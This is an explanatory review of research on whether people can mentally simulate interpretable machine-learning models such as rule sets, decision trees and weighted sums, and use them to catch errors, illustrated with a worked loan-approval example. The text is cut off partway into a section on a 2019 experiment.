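# How much of a model's structure people can simulate and use to catch its errors

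## What it means to simulate a model, and what limits people who try

A machine-learning model is a procedure that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. It takes facts about, say, a loan applicant or a patient and returns a score, a diagnosis or a yes-or-no answer. Some models are short enough to print on a sheet of paper. Researchers call a model transparent when its users can see the rules, branches or coefficients behind the output, and a black box when they see only the output. A common argument for transparent models in lending, medicine and criminal justice is that people can oversee a model if they can read it.

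The argument depends on the claim that people can work out what a printed model will do, and that this helps them catch its mistakes. Most of the basic experiments on this claim date from 2011 to 2021, but psychologists had measured some of the relevant human limits well before then.

### One loan decision in four forms

Suppose a lender knows three facts about each applicant: annual income, the share of income spent on debt repayments, and the number of late payments in the past two years. One applicant earns $36,000, spends 45% of it on debt repayments, and has never paid late.

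A rule set, also called a decision set, is a list of if-then rules that a reader can take one at a time, usually with a default for anyone the rules miss:

- If the applicant has three or more late payments, refuse.
- If debts take more than 40% of income and income is below $50,000, refuse.
- If neither rule applies, approve.

The second rule covers this applicant, so the answer is "refuse".

A decision tree arranges the same tests as a series of forks. The first test, at the root, is whether the applicant has three or more late payments. If so, the answer is "refuse". If not, the next test is whether debts exceed 40% of income. If they do not, the answer is "approve". If they do, the last test gives "refuse" for incomes below $50,000 and "approve" for the rest. The end points are called leaves, and the number of tests from the root to a leaf is the path depth. It is three for this applicant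 and one for somebody with four late payments. The tree and the rule set give the same answer for every possible applicant.

A weighted sum multiplies each fact by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. Here the lender takes income in thousands of dollars, subtracts the debt share in percent, subtracts 10 for each late payment, and approves at zero or above. The applicant scores 36 − 45 − 0 = −9, so the result is again a refusal. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, uses a curve to turn such a sum into a probability. Lipton noted in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason.

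An ensemble combines the outputs of many smaller models. Real ones often contain hundreds of trees, but three are enough to show the idea:

- Tree A: refuse for three or more late payments; otherwise refuse if debts exceed 40% of income.
- Tree B: approve at $50,000 or more; below that, refuse if debts exceed 30% of income.
- Tree C: refuse for any late payment; otherwise refuse if income is below $25,000.

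Each tree outputs either "approve" or "refuse", and the ensemble outputs the majority answer. For the applicant, trees A and B output "refuse" and tree C outputs "approve", so the ensemble outputs "refuse".

### Seeing the whole model, or stepping through it

Simulatability is how well a person can work out what a model will output for a given input without running it on a computer. Lipton's strict definition requires that a person can contemplate the entire model at once. His looser one requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time.

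A decision tree can be too large for anyone to hold in mind even when each prediction takes only a few steps. A full tree with ten tests on every path has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, but any one applicant goes through only ten tests. Lipton therefore suggested two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. He also concluded that no type of model is interpretable by nature, which advocates of transparent models tend to overlook. A deep tree, an unwieldy rule list or a weighted sum of very many features may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about rules, since people can't work through a very large number of them in their heads, even if each rule is simple.

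Lipton did not specify what counts as "reasonable" time. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wanted experiments to settle such questions, and complained that the field was relying on a feeling of "you'll know it when you see it". In the test they called forward simulation, a person receives an explanation (which may be the model itself) and an input, and must predict the model's output "regardless of the true output". They also accepted stand-ins such as the depth of a tree, but only after experiments with people had shown that the stand-in tracks human performance.

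Proxies for simulatability are still common. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts Lipton's definition and limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable. This is sensible, but the right limit depends on what people can do with trees of different depths.

### Five tasks for an overseer

"Understanding the model" can mean any of the following.

1. Predicting the output: what will the model give for this applicant?
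2. Verification: somebody states that the model gives "refuse". Does that follow from the model and the applicant's details?
3. Counterfactual simulation, or predicting a change: would the answer differ if debts took 38% of income?
4. Noticing that the output is wrong about the world: would this applicant in fact repay?
5. Overriding: setting the output aside and deciding differently.

The first three concern only the model. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested them separately, which makes sense because they demand different work. A reader can verify a refusal from the rule set by finding one rule that fits, but verifying an approval requires checking that no refusing rule fits. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a defence lawyer who wants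 to confirm that software calculated a client's risk score correctly, and then to argue about how much small changes in the client's details would affect it.

Predicting a change can be awkward even when the original answer was easy. All four versions of the loan model refuse the applicant at a debt share of 45%. At 38% they no longer agree:

| Form | Debts at 45% of income | Debts at 38% of income |
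|---|---|---|
| Rule set | Refuse (second rule applies) | Approve (no refusing rule applies) |
| Decision tree | Refuse (after three tests) | Approve (after two tests) |
| Weighted sum | Refuse (score −9) | Refuse (score −2) |
| Three-tree ensemble | Refuse (two votes to one) | Approve (two votes to one) |

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's main version of this task, the person must find a change that would produce a desired output. For the weighted sum, the debt share would have to fall to 36%. Slack and colleagues instead gave people the change and asked for the new output.

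The kind of help people need may differ between these tasks too. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) compared types of explanation using computer-modelled users. Explanations that stay stable across similar inputs worked best for predicting a change. Sparse explanations, which require fewer operations, worked best for predicting an output under time pressure. Modelled users are weaker evidence than real ones, but the result is a reason not to treat a single score as a measure of general understanding.

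Noticing a model's error is a different task from simulating the model. Suppose the applicant makes the last payment on a car next month, after which debts will take 15% of income, and would repay the loan without trouble. The lender's form has no box for the end date of a debt, so a clerk can run the rule set, the tree, the weighted sum and the ensemble correctly and get "refuse" every time, which is the wrong answer. The clerk would still score 100% in a forward-simulation experiment, because the scoring compares the clerk's answer with the model's and not with whether the applicant would repay.

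The clerk would catch the mistake by knowing about the car, because the arithmetic alone would not raise the suspicion. Simulation becomes useful after that. Entering 15% instead of 45% changes the answer to "approve" in all four forms, and the clerk can then see that the debt figure was behind the refusal. Slack and colleagues similarly treated their own tasks as a lower bound. A model should not be called interpretable if people cannot run it or say what a small change does, but being able to do so does not show much on its own.

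Reading a model sometimes leads a person to suspect an error. Lipton recounts a case, from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low. A doctor who sees that asthma lowers the score has good reason to ask why, but somebody without medical knowledge could compute the same score correctly and see nothing odd.

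People who can predict how a model responds to changes can even make its outputs worse. Lipton observes that borrowers who know how a credit score responds to their debt ratio can improve that ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before. This raises their score without changing their ability to repay.

Noticing an error and deciding to override the model are separate steps. A person can spot an error and still let it through, or override an output that was right. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, makes people more likely to let errors through.

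### How much people can hold and combine

To run a model mentally, a person has to hold its rules, the details of the case and any half-finished result at the same time in what psychologists call working memory. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, put the limit of working memory at about seven items, roughly as many digits or words as an adult can repeat without error. An item can be any familiar unit, which Miller called a chunk. Most people who know the abbreviations can remember FBICIAUSA, because they store it as FBI, CIA and USA.

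*The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) put the limit lower than seven, at an average of about four chunks, with a range of three to five. It reviewed experiments that stopped people from rehearsing items or grouping them into larger units. Miller did not object to the lower number. In emails that Cowan published in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* (2015), he recalled knowing in 1954 that the span for a running list "was only about 4".

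Researchers still dispute the exact figure. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared a task that usually yields an estimate near four with one that researchers cite for a limit nearer seven. The estimates differed by one unit when people saw the first task's display only briefly. They suggest that both tasks draw on the same capacity, but that the brief task uses one unit of it for the procedure. If so, people working through a model need capacity for knowing what to do next as well as for the numbers. By a rough count, someone adding up the lender's weighted sum mentally, with three inputs, has to hold four things: the running total, the next fact, its coefficient and their place in the procedure.

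Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, still take three or four items as the normal capacity for simple visual material. Their participants used that capacity better when the items arrived in clear sets with pauses between them, and most of the benefit disappeared when the experimenters removed the pauses or mixed the sets together. A model's layout may therefore matter as well as its length. One way to group conditions is to give them a name. The lender could define "stretched" as having debts above 40% of income and an income below $50,000, and then write "if stretched, refuse". Lage and colleagues call a newly defined concept of this kind a cognitive chunk. Unlike "FBI", it is unfamiliar, so the reader has to work it out before applying the rule.

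Besides storing information, some problems require a person to consider several variables jointly. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment using such problems. Thirty academics, all used to reading this type of data, saw bar graphs of invented results and had to complete a sentence describing the pattern. In a two-way interaction, people's preference for fresh over frozen cakes might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. In a three-way interaction, that difference depends on another variable, and the problems went up to five-way interactions. For the key comparisons, the researchers kept the number of bars and the amount of text as equal as they could, so that harder problems would not simply be longer.

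Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. The academics did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Their confidence also dropped. A news account, *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), quotes remarks such as "I kept losing information". Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are about the most people can process together.

The loan policy already contains a three-way interaction, because debt matters only when income is low and the applicant has fewer than three late payments. With one more such condition, a reader trying to understand the whole policy would reach the limit in Halford's experiment. Following the tree for a single applicant is far easier, because each fork involves one fact.

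Patterns also differ in how hard they are to learn from examples. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, looked at categories defined by yes-or-no features and measured each by the length of the shortest logical formula that describes it, counting every mention of a feature. The loan policy makes a convenient illustration. Let *a* stand for three or more late payments, *b* for debts above 40% and *c* for income below $50,000, and let a prime mean "not". The three features allow eight combinations, of which the lender approves three:

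*a′b′c′* + *a′b′c* + *a′bc′*

That list mentions features nine times. It shortens to *a′(bc)′*, "not *a*, and not both *b* and *c*", which mentions them three times, so the policy has a complexity of 3. Another lender might also approve three of the eight combinations, but choose *a′b′c′*, *a′bc* and *ab′c*. That policy has a complexity of 8, despite having the same number of features and approvals, because there is much less pattern to use in shortening its formula.

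Feldman tested 41 forms, including both of these, on 215 people. Participants saw pictures of invented amoebas whose nuclei varied in features such as shape and size. For 10 to 20 seconds, a screen showed every possible amoeba, sorted into examples and non-examples of a species. Participants then classified the amoebas one by one from memory. They did worse when the shortest formula was longer, and better when the smaller group was labeled "examples". Together these two factors explained about half of the variation in performance, which is a lot for such a simple measure.

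Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important within the restricted domain of yes-or-no categories and asked how far it would extend beyond that domain. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found that description length also accounted well for how people learned a range of two-dimensional categories. But nobody in the amoeba experiment read a rule, so the finding applies most directly to people who have to learn a model's behaviour, or the pattern of its mistakes, from the cases they happen to see.

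### In the head and on paper

Neither Miller's nor Cowan's number sets the maximum size of a usable model. Cowan excluded experiments in which the items stayed in view while people answered, because people could then look again and refill the store, as they can with a printed model. He also excluded tasks such as mental arithmetic, in which intermediate results compete for storage and people may hold fewer than four items.

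Most later experiments on models keep the rules, tree or coefficients on the screen, and some give participants more help. Slack and colleagues gave participants a worksheet for logistic regression, on which they multiplied each input by its coefficient, wrote the product in a box, and then added down the column. The worksheets for neural networks had the same layout, with one page per layer. When participants then had to predict the effect of a small change in the input, they could see their earlier figures but had no blank boxes for a second calculation, so they had to do more of the work in their heads.

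When everything is written down, the main burden is the number of steps. The operation count is the number of comparisons and arithmetic steps a model performs on one input. For the loan applicant, the tree takes three comparisons, the weighted sum takes three multiplications, two additions and a comparison, and the ensemble takes six comparisons and a count of votes. Each step is easy, but more steps make a slip more likely. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, finishes ten steps without a slip about 90% of the time and a hundred steps about 37% of the time.

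Overloaded people may also change the task without meaning to. The University of Queensland (2005), in its statement on Halford's experiment, warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version that leaves out some factors. A loan clerk in a hurry might remember "refuse if debts are above 40%" and forget the condition about income. The clerk would still agree with the model on many applicants, and might never notice the cases where they differ.

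### How experimenters score the answers

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) points out that no standard protocol exists for measuring simulatability. That study counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. Such a score means little unless we know what guessing would achieve. With two equally common answers, chance is 50%. If a model approves nine applicants in ten, a participant who always answers "approve" scores 90% without looking at the model. Slack and colleagues guarded against this by choosing cases in which half the original inputs gave a positive answer, half the altered inputs did, and the alteration changed the answer half the time.

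A second kind of baseline is a predictor's accuracy without an explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees a question, a language model's answer and an altered question, and predicts how the model will answer the altered one. The predictor does this first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one, and any gain in accuracy measures what the explanation contributed.

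Experimenters usually record time as well, since a correct answer that takes ten minutes is of little use to someone with a queue of cases. For models that output a number, they can measure deviation, the absolute difference between the person's estimate of the output and the model's actual output. A clerk who puts the applicant's score at −5, when the weighted sum gives −9, is off by 4. An experiment has to measure separately how far the clerk's own judgment of the applicant is from what later happens.

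## Rule sets: the number of rules, their length and the concepts they define

To work out a rule set's output for one case, a person has to find the rules that apply and combine them. In a 2019 study, Lage and colleagues measured how much harder this becomes as a rule set grows. They ran six experiments, each with 150 people recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

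### Recipes and medicines for aliens

The instructions described a machine-learning system that had studied a group of aliens. In three of the experiments it recommended food to suit each alien's mood and circumstances, and in the other three, medicine for their symptoms. Participants had to rely on the rules because nobody has prior opinions about what an alien should eat. The researchers wrote the rules by hand in the style of a learned model. Under one rule, an alien who was grumpy on a rainy day wanted dairy or vegetables. A box on the screen listed the foods in each category.

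In the simulation task, participants chose something the rules allowed. In the verification task, they judged whether a recommendation agreed with the rules. In the counterfactual task, they judged whether changing one fact about the alien changed the verdict on the recommendation.

Two experiments, one with food and one with medicine, varied the size of the rule set, which had 2, 5 or 10 lines, with two or five terms in the output part of each line. Two more varied the number of newly defined concepts, or cognitive chunks, using one, three or five. Each concept was either named and defined on its own line, or its conditions were written out wherever the rules used it. The last two experiments varied how often the relevant facts appeared in the rules. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed.

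They then used regression to estimate how much each change added to the time people took to reach a correct answer:

| Change to the rule set | Effect on time, in seconds (range over food and medicine) |
|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 to +1.2 |
| One more term in each output | +1.6 to +2.4 |
| One more cognitive chunk | +5.9 to +6.0 |
| Spelling chunks out instead of naming them | −7.9 to −13.0 |
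| One more appearance of the relevant facts | +0.9 to +1.9 (not significant) |

Going from 2 lines to 10 added 8 or 9 seconds, and going from one new concept to five added about 24. Each new concept therefore added as much time as five or six extra lines. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, the conference version of the same work, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that new concepts had the largest effect, followed by size and then repetition. Designers of rule sets often reduce repetition by keeping rules from overlapping, but these results suggest that limiting length and new concepts matters more.

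The effects of extra lines and extra chunks are not fully comparable. In the size experiments, the facts a participant needed appeared three times whether the rule set had 2 lines or 10, so participants could skip much of a longer rule set, and coloured words helped them do so. In the other pair of experiments, the answer depended on every chunk, so each one added work. One second per rule may therefore be too low an estimate for a lender whose ten rules all bear on the same applicant. The effect of extra lines is also less certain than the effect of extra chunks. After a correction for the number of tests, it was significant in only one of the two domains. The technical report's text lists one domain as significant, and its table lists the other.

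None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but the type of question did. Counterfactual answers were less accurate than simulation answers in all six experiments, significantly so in five, even though random guessing would get half of the counterfactual questions right. The regressions imply that somebody who gets 95% of simulation questions right would get 78% to 93% of counterfactual ones right, depending on the experiment. Counterfactual questions also took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer.

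Verification took 4 to 16 seconds longer than simulation. Lage and colleagues think people first worked out the output themselves and then compared it with the recommendation. If so, giving an overseer an answer to check does not save the work of simulating the model.

These results exclude everyone who failed to get a full set of three practice questions right in two attempts, as well as six people who spent more than five minutes on a single question. That left 367 of the 900 recruits, or 41%. The researchers say that many of the others were rushing to collect their payment, but some may have tried and found the rules too hard. Accuracy would therefore probably be lower in an unselected group of readers.

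Participants also had no deadline. Lage and colleagues expect that if time were short, people would make more errors on the rule sets that took them longer. Their pilot studies support this: accuracy was much lower when participants had to answer quickly, because they preferred to submit something as time ran out. A clerk who might handle a ten-line rule set with five special concepts perfectly well in five minutes per application might make mistakes if given only thirty seconds.

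### Why named concepts slowed people down

Giving a name to a group of conditions in a rule set made people slower in two studies, although the researchers in both expected it to save time. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, tested only verification, and their participants seemed to prefer one complex line to several simpler ones. A year later, Lage and colleagues also found a slowdown, using all three tasks.

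The lender's "stretched" rule shows how this can happen. A clerk who reaches the line "if stretched, refuse" has to find the definition, check the applicant's debts and income against it, remember the result and return to the rule. If the rule lists both conditions itself, the clerk can check them while reading it. Lage and colleagues suggest that the extra lines for definitions may also make a rule set harder to scan, and that better highlighting might remove the problem.

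Participants also had no chance to get used to the names, because every question was about a new alien with new rules, and a named concept appeared only twice in the rules that used it. The experiments did not test readers like a loan officer who has applied the word "stretched" every day for a year and may no longer need to look it up. Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and colleagues (2016) in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes saved time. The finding is best read as a warning about using terms that readers have only just learned.

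### Tables, trees and ordered lists

The same policy can be easier or harder to use depending on its layout. A decision table gives each combination of conditions its own row:

| Late payments | Debts | Income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | Any | Any | Refuse |
| 0 to 2 | 40% or less | Any | Approve |
| 0 to 2 | Above 40% | $50,000 or more | Approve |
| 0 to 2 | Above 40% | Below $50,000 | Refuse |

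*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables with decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and "oblique" rules. An oblique rule sets a limit on a weighted combination of features, for example "refuse if income in thousands minus debt share in percent is below zero". People were most accurate, fastest and most confident with the tables, and liked them best. A likely reason is that every applicant fits exactly one row and each fact is always in the same column.

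The experiment also compared models of different sizes. *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) reports that larger models led to less accurate, slower and less confident answers, although the relationship was weaker in parts of the study. Huysmans and colleagues proposed that beyond some level of complexity a model is no longer useful in practice. Their results show an effect of size on accuracy, but those of Lage and colleagues do not. The strict practice test and the instruction to put accuracy first may partly explain the difference.

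Rules can also depend on their order. Here is the loan policy as an ordered list:

1. If the applicant has three or more late payments, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debts take 40% of income or less, approve.
3. Otherwise, if income is below $50,000, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

The third line applies only to applicants with fewer than three late payments and debts above 40%, but a reader has to get those conditions from the lines above. On its own, the line seems to refuse everyone who earns less than $50,000. In a rule set, a reader can understand each rule without the others, except for the default.

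In 2016, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec compared rule sets with ordered lists of rules. Forty-seven students on a data-mining course saw one or the other for diagnosing six diseases. Asked to describe in words which patients the model would assign to a disease, students gave correct descriptions 81% of the time with the rule set and 17% with the list. A correct description took just under two minutes with the rule set and more than six and a half with the list. A common mistake with the list was to forget that a rule applies only if none of the earlier ones does. Lage and colleagues cite the study as evidence that rule sets are easier to interpret.

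The students did much better on true-or-false questions about a patient with a few stated symptoms, scoring 97% with the rule set and 82% with the list. Order seems to matter most to people who want to understand the whole model. But different learning methods produced the rule set and the list, so the two models differed in content as well as layout, and the experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from order.

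A person can simulate an ordered rule list correctly and still get a counterfactual question about it wrong. *No silver bullet* gives an example with five yes-or-no features. When all five are present, the third rule determines the output, and that rule requires all five. Removing the fourth feature would not change the output, because a later rule then gives the same answer. The first two features are enough to determine the output. A reader who doesn't run the whole list again might conclude that the fourth feature matters because the third rule requires it.

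### Convincing rules and usable rules

Overseers also have to decide whether a rule looks reasonable. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a rule plausible if people are likely to accept it as an explanation, and they questioned the usual assumption that shorter rules are more plausible. One rule that a program learned from data on mushrooms classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul. Another does so if the mushroom has a white veil, close gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk. Each rule covers roughly 2,200 poisonous mushrooms in the data and no edible ones, but the second sounds more like a description of a kind of mushroom.

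The researchers showed people 158 pairs of rules, one shorter and one longer, that covered a similar number of cases, and collected 1,002 judgments of which was more plausible. They measured the link between length and preference on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link. People tended to prefer the longer rules about mushrooms (0.37) and the quality of life in cities (0.20). For traffic accidents and film ratings, the link was close to zero.

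Part of the preference for longer rules may come from misreading "and". Somebody who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites both groups, not just the colleagues who are also friends. People who read a rule this way would think that an extra condition makes it cover more cases, when it can only reduce the number or leave it unchanged. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with people who had to pass test questions on the logical meaning of "and". The preference disappeared for cities, but for mushrooms it only fell to 0.28.

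In another experiment, participants saw how often each film rule had been right and how many films it covered. In one pair, one rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the other for 29 of 55 (53%). The second percentage is much less reliable because the rule covers so few films. People's preferences followed the percentages and showed no significant link with the number of films. People who judge rules this way can miss faulty ones, since a rule that fits a handful of past cases by luck can have an excellent percentage.

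Knowledge of the subject also seems to affect what size of model people prefer. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 100 students found larger models easier to understand for data on labour, which they probably knew something about, but preferred smaller models for contact lenses, which were probably less familiar. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. Asking experts which rules they find acceptable may therefore favour longer rules, which take more time to apply.

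### When learned rules make people worse

A harder test of a rule is whether it improves people's own performance. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces this test to the computer scientist Donald Michie, who in 1988 called a program an "ultra-strong" learner if it could teach people what it had learned, so that they did better than by studying the data alone. Muggleton and colleagues first demonstrated this experimentally in 2018. Their participants could not reliably work out a concept from examples, but could apply a program's definition of it to new cases.

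Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that such help can also do harm. They disguised noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) as a game about capturing islands so players would not recognise it. Everyone took a test, practised on nine positions with the right answers shown, and took a second test. During practice, half of the players also saw explanations based on rules a program had learned.

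The rules covered positions that the player could win in one, two or three moves. For one move, the rule is to make the winning move. For two, the rule is to make a move that leaves the player with two pairs and the opponent with none. A pair is two marks in a line with the third space empty. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player wins with the other. The rule for three moves builds on the rule for two and has seven clauses when written out in full.

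The main comparison had 29 players in each group, all with middling scores on the first test. Explanations made no difference on one-move wins. Players who saw them did significantly better on two-move wins but got worse on three-move wins.

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. The first is on the size of what a person has to learn. They treat learning as a search through possible sets of rules, and estimate the largest search a group can manage as

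B = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here *n* is the number of clauses the group can take in, *m* is the number of templates for a clause, *p* is the number of basic relations that clauses can use, and *j* is the largest number of conditions in a clause. In this game *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possibilities by 32. Four clauses give about a million possibilities and seven give about 34 billion. The theory predicts that rules with more clauses than the group can take in do harm, because people learn only part of them.

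The second limit is on the work needed to use the rule, which Ai and colleagues estimate by adding up the symbols a person has to process at each step. A rule can help only if it takes less work than solving the problem with the basic rules of the game. For a one-move win it takes just as much, since both methods amount to looking for a winning move. For a two-move win, counting pairs takes less work than imagining every reply. The three-move rule also saves work for anyone who masters it, but on their account it is too large to learn in a short session.

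The evidence for the exact limits is weak. Ai and colleagues set the limit at two clauses for the online players and four for a group of students, based on how much of the three-move strategy people could describe in writing. They then used these limits to explain results from the same experiment. The student comparison had only nine people and showed no clear effect. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect either. The harm itself was statistically significant, but it appeared in one type of position in one game.

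These players also had to answer the second test from memory, unlike a clerk who can keep the rules on the desk. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) places the first limit at the point where the search becomes too large for working memory. The window is most relevant to overseers who learn a model's rules in a training course and then work without the rules in front of them.

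Language models can now write such explanations, but a more recent trial found no benefit from them. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people how to choose the first test when looking for a fault in an electrical circuit. The best choice rules out about half of the possible faults whatever the result. Some participants learned from examples alone, some also read short explanations by experts, and some read longer ones that language models had written from learned rules. They then tested everyone on circuits and on similar problems with water pipes and ordered lists.

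The experts' explanations helped people who had started with higher scores. The language models' explanations gave no advantage over examples alone, although a panel of three language models had rated them better. Two of those three models had also generated the explanations used in the trial. The researchers call their results exploratory and suggest that the explanations were too complex for the difficulty of the task. Several of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may produce better explanations. Still, the trial is a reason to test explanations on people before trusting a language model's rating of them.

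### Cutting a loan model from 42 features to 7

In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) measured what is lost when a long model is shortened to make it easier to use. They started with an equation that predicts loan defaults by multiplying 42 features together, each raised to its own power. Every part of it is visible, but few people could use it. The researchers cut it to seven features and then simplified it further in three ways.

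A "directional rule" says only whether each feature should be high or low. A scorecard gives points for yes-or-no conditions, such as 5 points for a low total payment, and flags a loan at 11 points out of 17. A tally counts the conditions and flags a loan if at least six of the seven hold. The researchers scored each version on how well it picked out the loans that defaulted, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.10:

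| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full equation, 42 features | 0.886 |
| Shortened equation, 7 features | 0.885 |
| Directional rule | 0.642 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 |
| Tally | 0.300 |

Dropping 35 features barely reduced performance. The directional rule, which keeps the exact amounts but not how strongly each feature counts, reduced it much more. Replacing the amounts with yes-or-no conditions, as the scorecard and tally do, reduced it the most. The losses varied between datasets, and for one set of credit-card customers the directional rule did as well as the full equation. The researchers split each feature at its median to keep the comparison simple, so a carefully designed scorecard should do better than this one.

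Thirty-six people, mostly finance professionals and AI researchers, then looked at the four short versions for loans and for online fraud. Between 92% and 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. This question is much easier than those in the alien experiments because it asks for the direction of one effect rather than the model's output. People can't work out an output from the directional rule, because it gives no cut-off for "high" and the calculation behind it uses exact amounts. Finance professionals still chose it in 57% of cases as the version they would use, while the AI researchers usually preferred the scorecard or tally.

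Simplifying a model can also change what it does in ways that readers would not guess. In one of the fraud models that Lumadjeng and colleagues print, the customer's sex has almost no influence: its exponent is 0.01, compared with 0.56 for the number of accounts sharing an internet address. The tally made from this model counts four conditions equally, including the customer's sex, and flags a purchase only if all four hold. The tally therefore never flags purchases by customers of the other sex. Anyone who reads the tally can see this and object to it, but they would be wrong to conclude that the original equation works the same way.

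## Decision trees and hand calculation: path depth and number of steps

Someone using a decision tree reads one test at a time and can ignore all branches that do not apply to the case. Experimenters can therefore vary the size of a tree separately from the number of tests a question requires to see which slows people down.

### Sorting animals with a tree

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) did this with an online survey of 98 questions. Their trees sorted animals into seven classes, such as mammals, birds and insects, by features such as whether the animal breathes or has a backbone. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves, and each fork had two to four branches. The 69 participants were data-mining and AI researchers, or staff and students of a university computing department. Fifty-two answered every question, and the other 17 did only the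 first task.

Four tasks measured how well people could use the trees:

- Classify: read an animal's features from a table and find its class.
- Explain: say which features would have to change, which would have to stay the same and which are irrelevant if the animal is to end up in a different class.
- Validate: judge whether the tree agrees with a general statement, for example that amphibians have a backbone and do not breathe.
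- Discover: find the feature that sets a few members of a class apart from the rest, as with birds that cannot fly.

The explain task is a form of counterfactual simulation in which people have to find the change themselves. In their earlier description of the survey's design, *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues give the medical example of finding which habits a patient at high risk of cancer would have to change to stay healthy.

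| Task | Mean time per answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 17.8 seconds | 97.6% |
| Explain | 27.3 seconds | 87.7% |
| Validate | 15.9 seconds | 96.0% |
| Discover | 25.9 seconds | 72.8% |

Some of the extra time on the explain task was spent clicking once for each level down to the leaf that the question required. The lower accuracy is harder to dismiss, and it agrees with Lage and colleagues' finding that people make more errors on counterfactual questions about rule sets than on simple prediction.

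Data-mining experts and students did equally well at validating statements, but experts did better on the explain questions (96% correct against 83%) and the discover task (89% against 64%). All the students had taken at least an introductory course in data mining. A person with that much training can follow a tree almost perfectly and still miss an oddity printed in it about a third of the time.

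### Why the path matters more than the size of the tree

Piltaver and colleagues define "question depth" as the depth of the deepest leaf a person must reach to answer a question. In the classify task this is the path depth, and across the survey it ranged from 1 to 7. They compared each person's answers to questions one step apart in depth, keeping the number of leaves and the number of branches per fork the same. In the classify task, the deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and people rated it significantly harder in 16. Depth had no effect on accuracy in that task. In the other three tasks, deeper questions also took longer and were rated harder, and accuracy consistently fell with depth, though not by a statistically significant amount.

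Extra leaves also slowed people down, but less than extra depth did, and mainly on nontrivial questions. The loan tree from the first section shows why. Suppose the lender stops refusing everybody with three or more late payments and adds twenty tests to that branch. The tree becomes several times larger, but the path for the applicant with no late payments is still three tests long. Depth and leaves differed less in their effects on the validate and discover tasks, because those tasks require reading more than one path.

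People took longer to check a negative statement about a tree than a positive one, and made more mistakes. Negative wording had a larger effect than added depth, leaves or branches. A policy that defines its exceptions with "unless" and "not" may therefore be harder to check than its length suggests.

The practical advice in the study is to put the tests that settle the most common cases at the top. To compare trees in this way, Piltaver and colleagues multiply the depth of each leaf by a weight and add up the results. If the weight is the share of cases that reach the leaf, the sum is the average number of tests per case. Say that 5% of the lender's applicants have three or more late payments, 65% leave the tree at the second test and 30% need all three. The average is then

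0.05 × 1 + 0.65 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 = 2.25 tests.

This arrangement saves time for a clerk who has to process everyone. It helps an overseer less, because the unusual cases end up on the longest paths. The model also had the fewest examples of these cases to learn from, so they are a sensible place to look for mistakes.

### Trees, sums and a small neural network

Piltaver's participants were skilled and the animals were familiar, so they could guess that an animal that gives milk is a mammal without consulting the tree. In a 2019 experiment, Slack and colleagues removed both advantages by recruiting 1,000 people with at least a high-school education through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and using invented data with features called *a*, *b* and so on. They analysed the answers of the 930 who got a simple addition right and said they had made a full effort.

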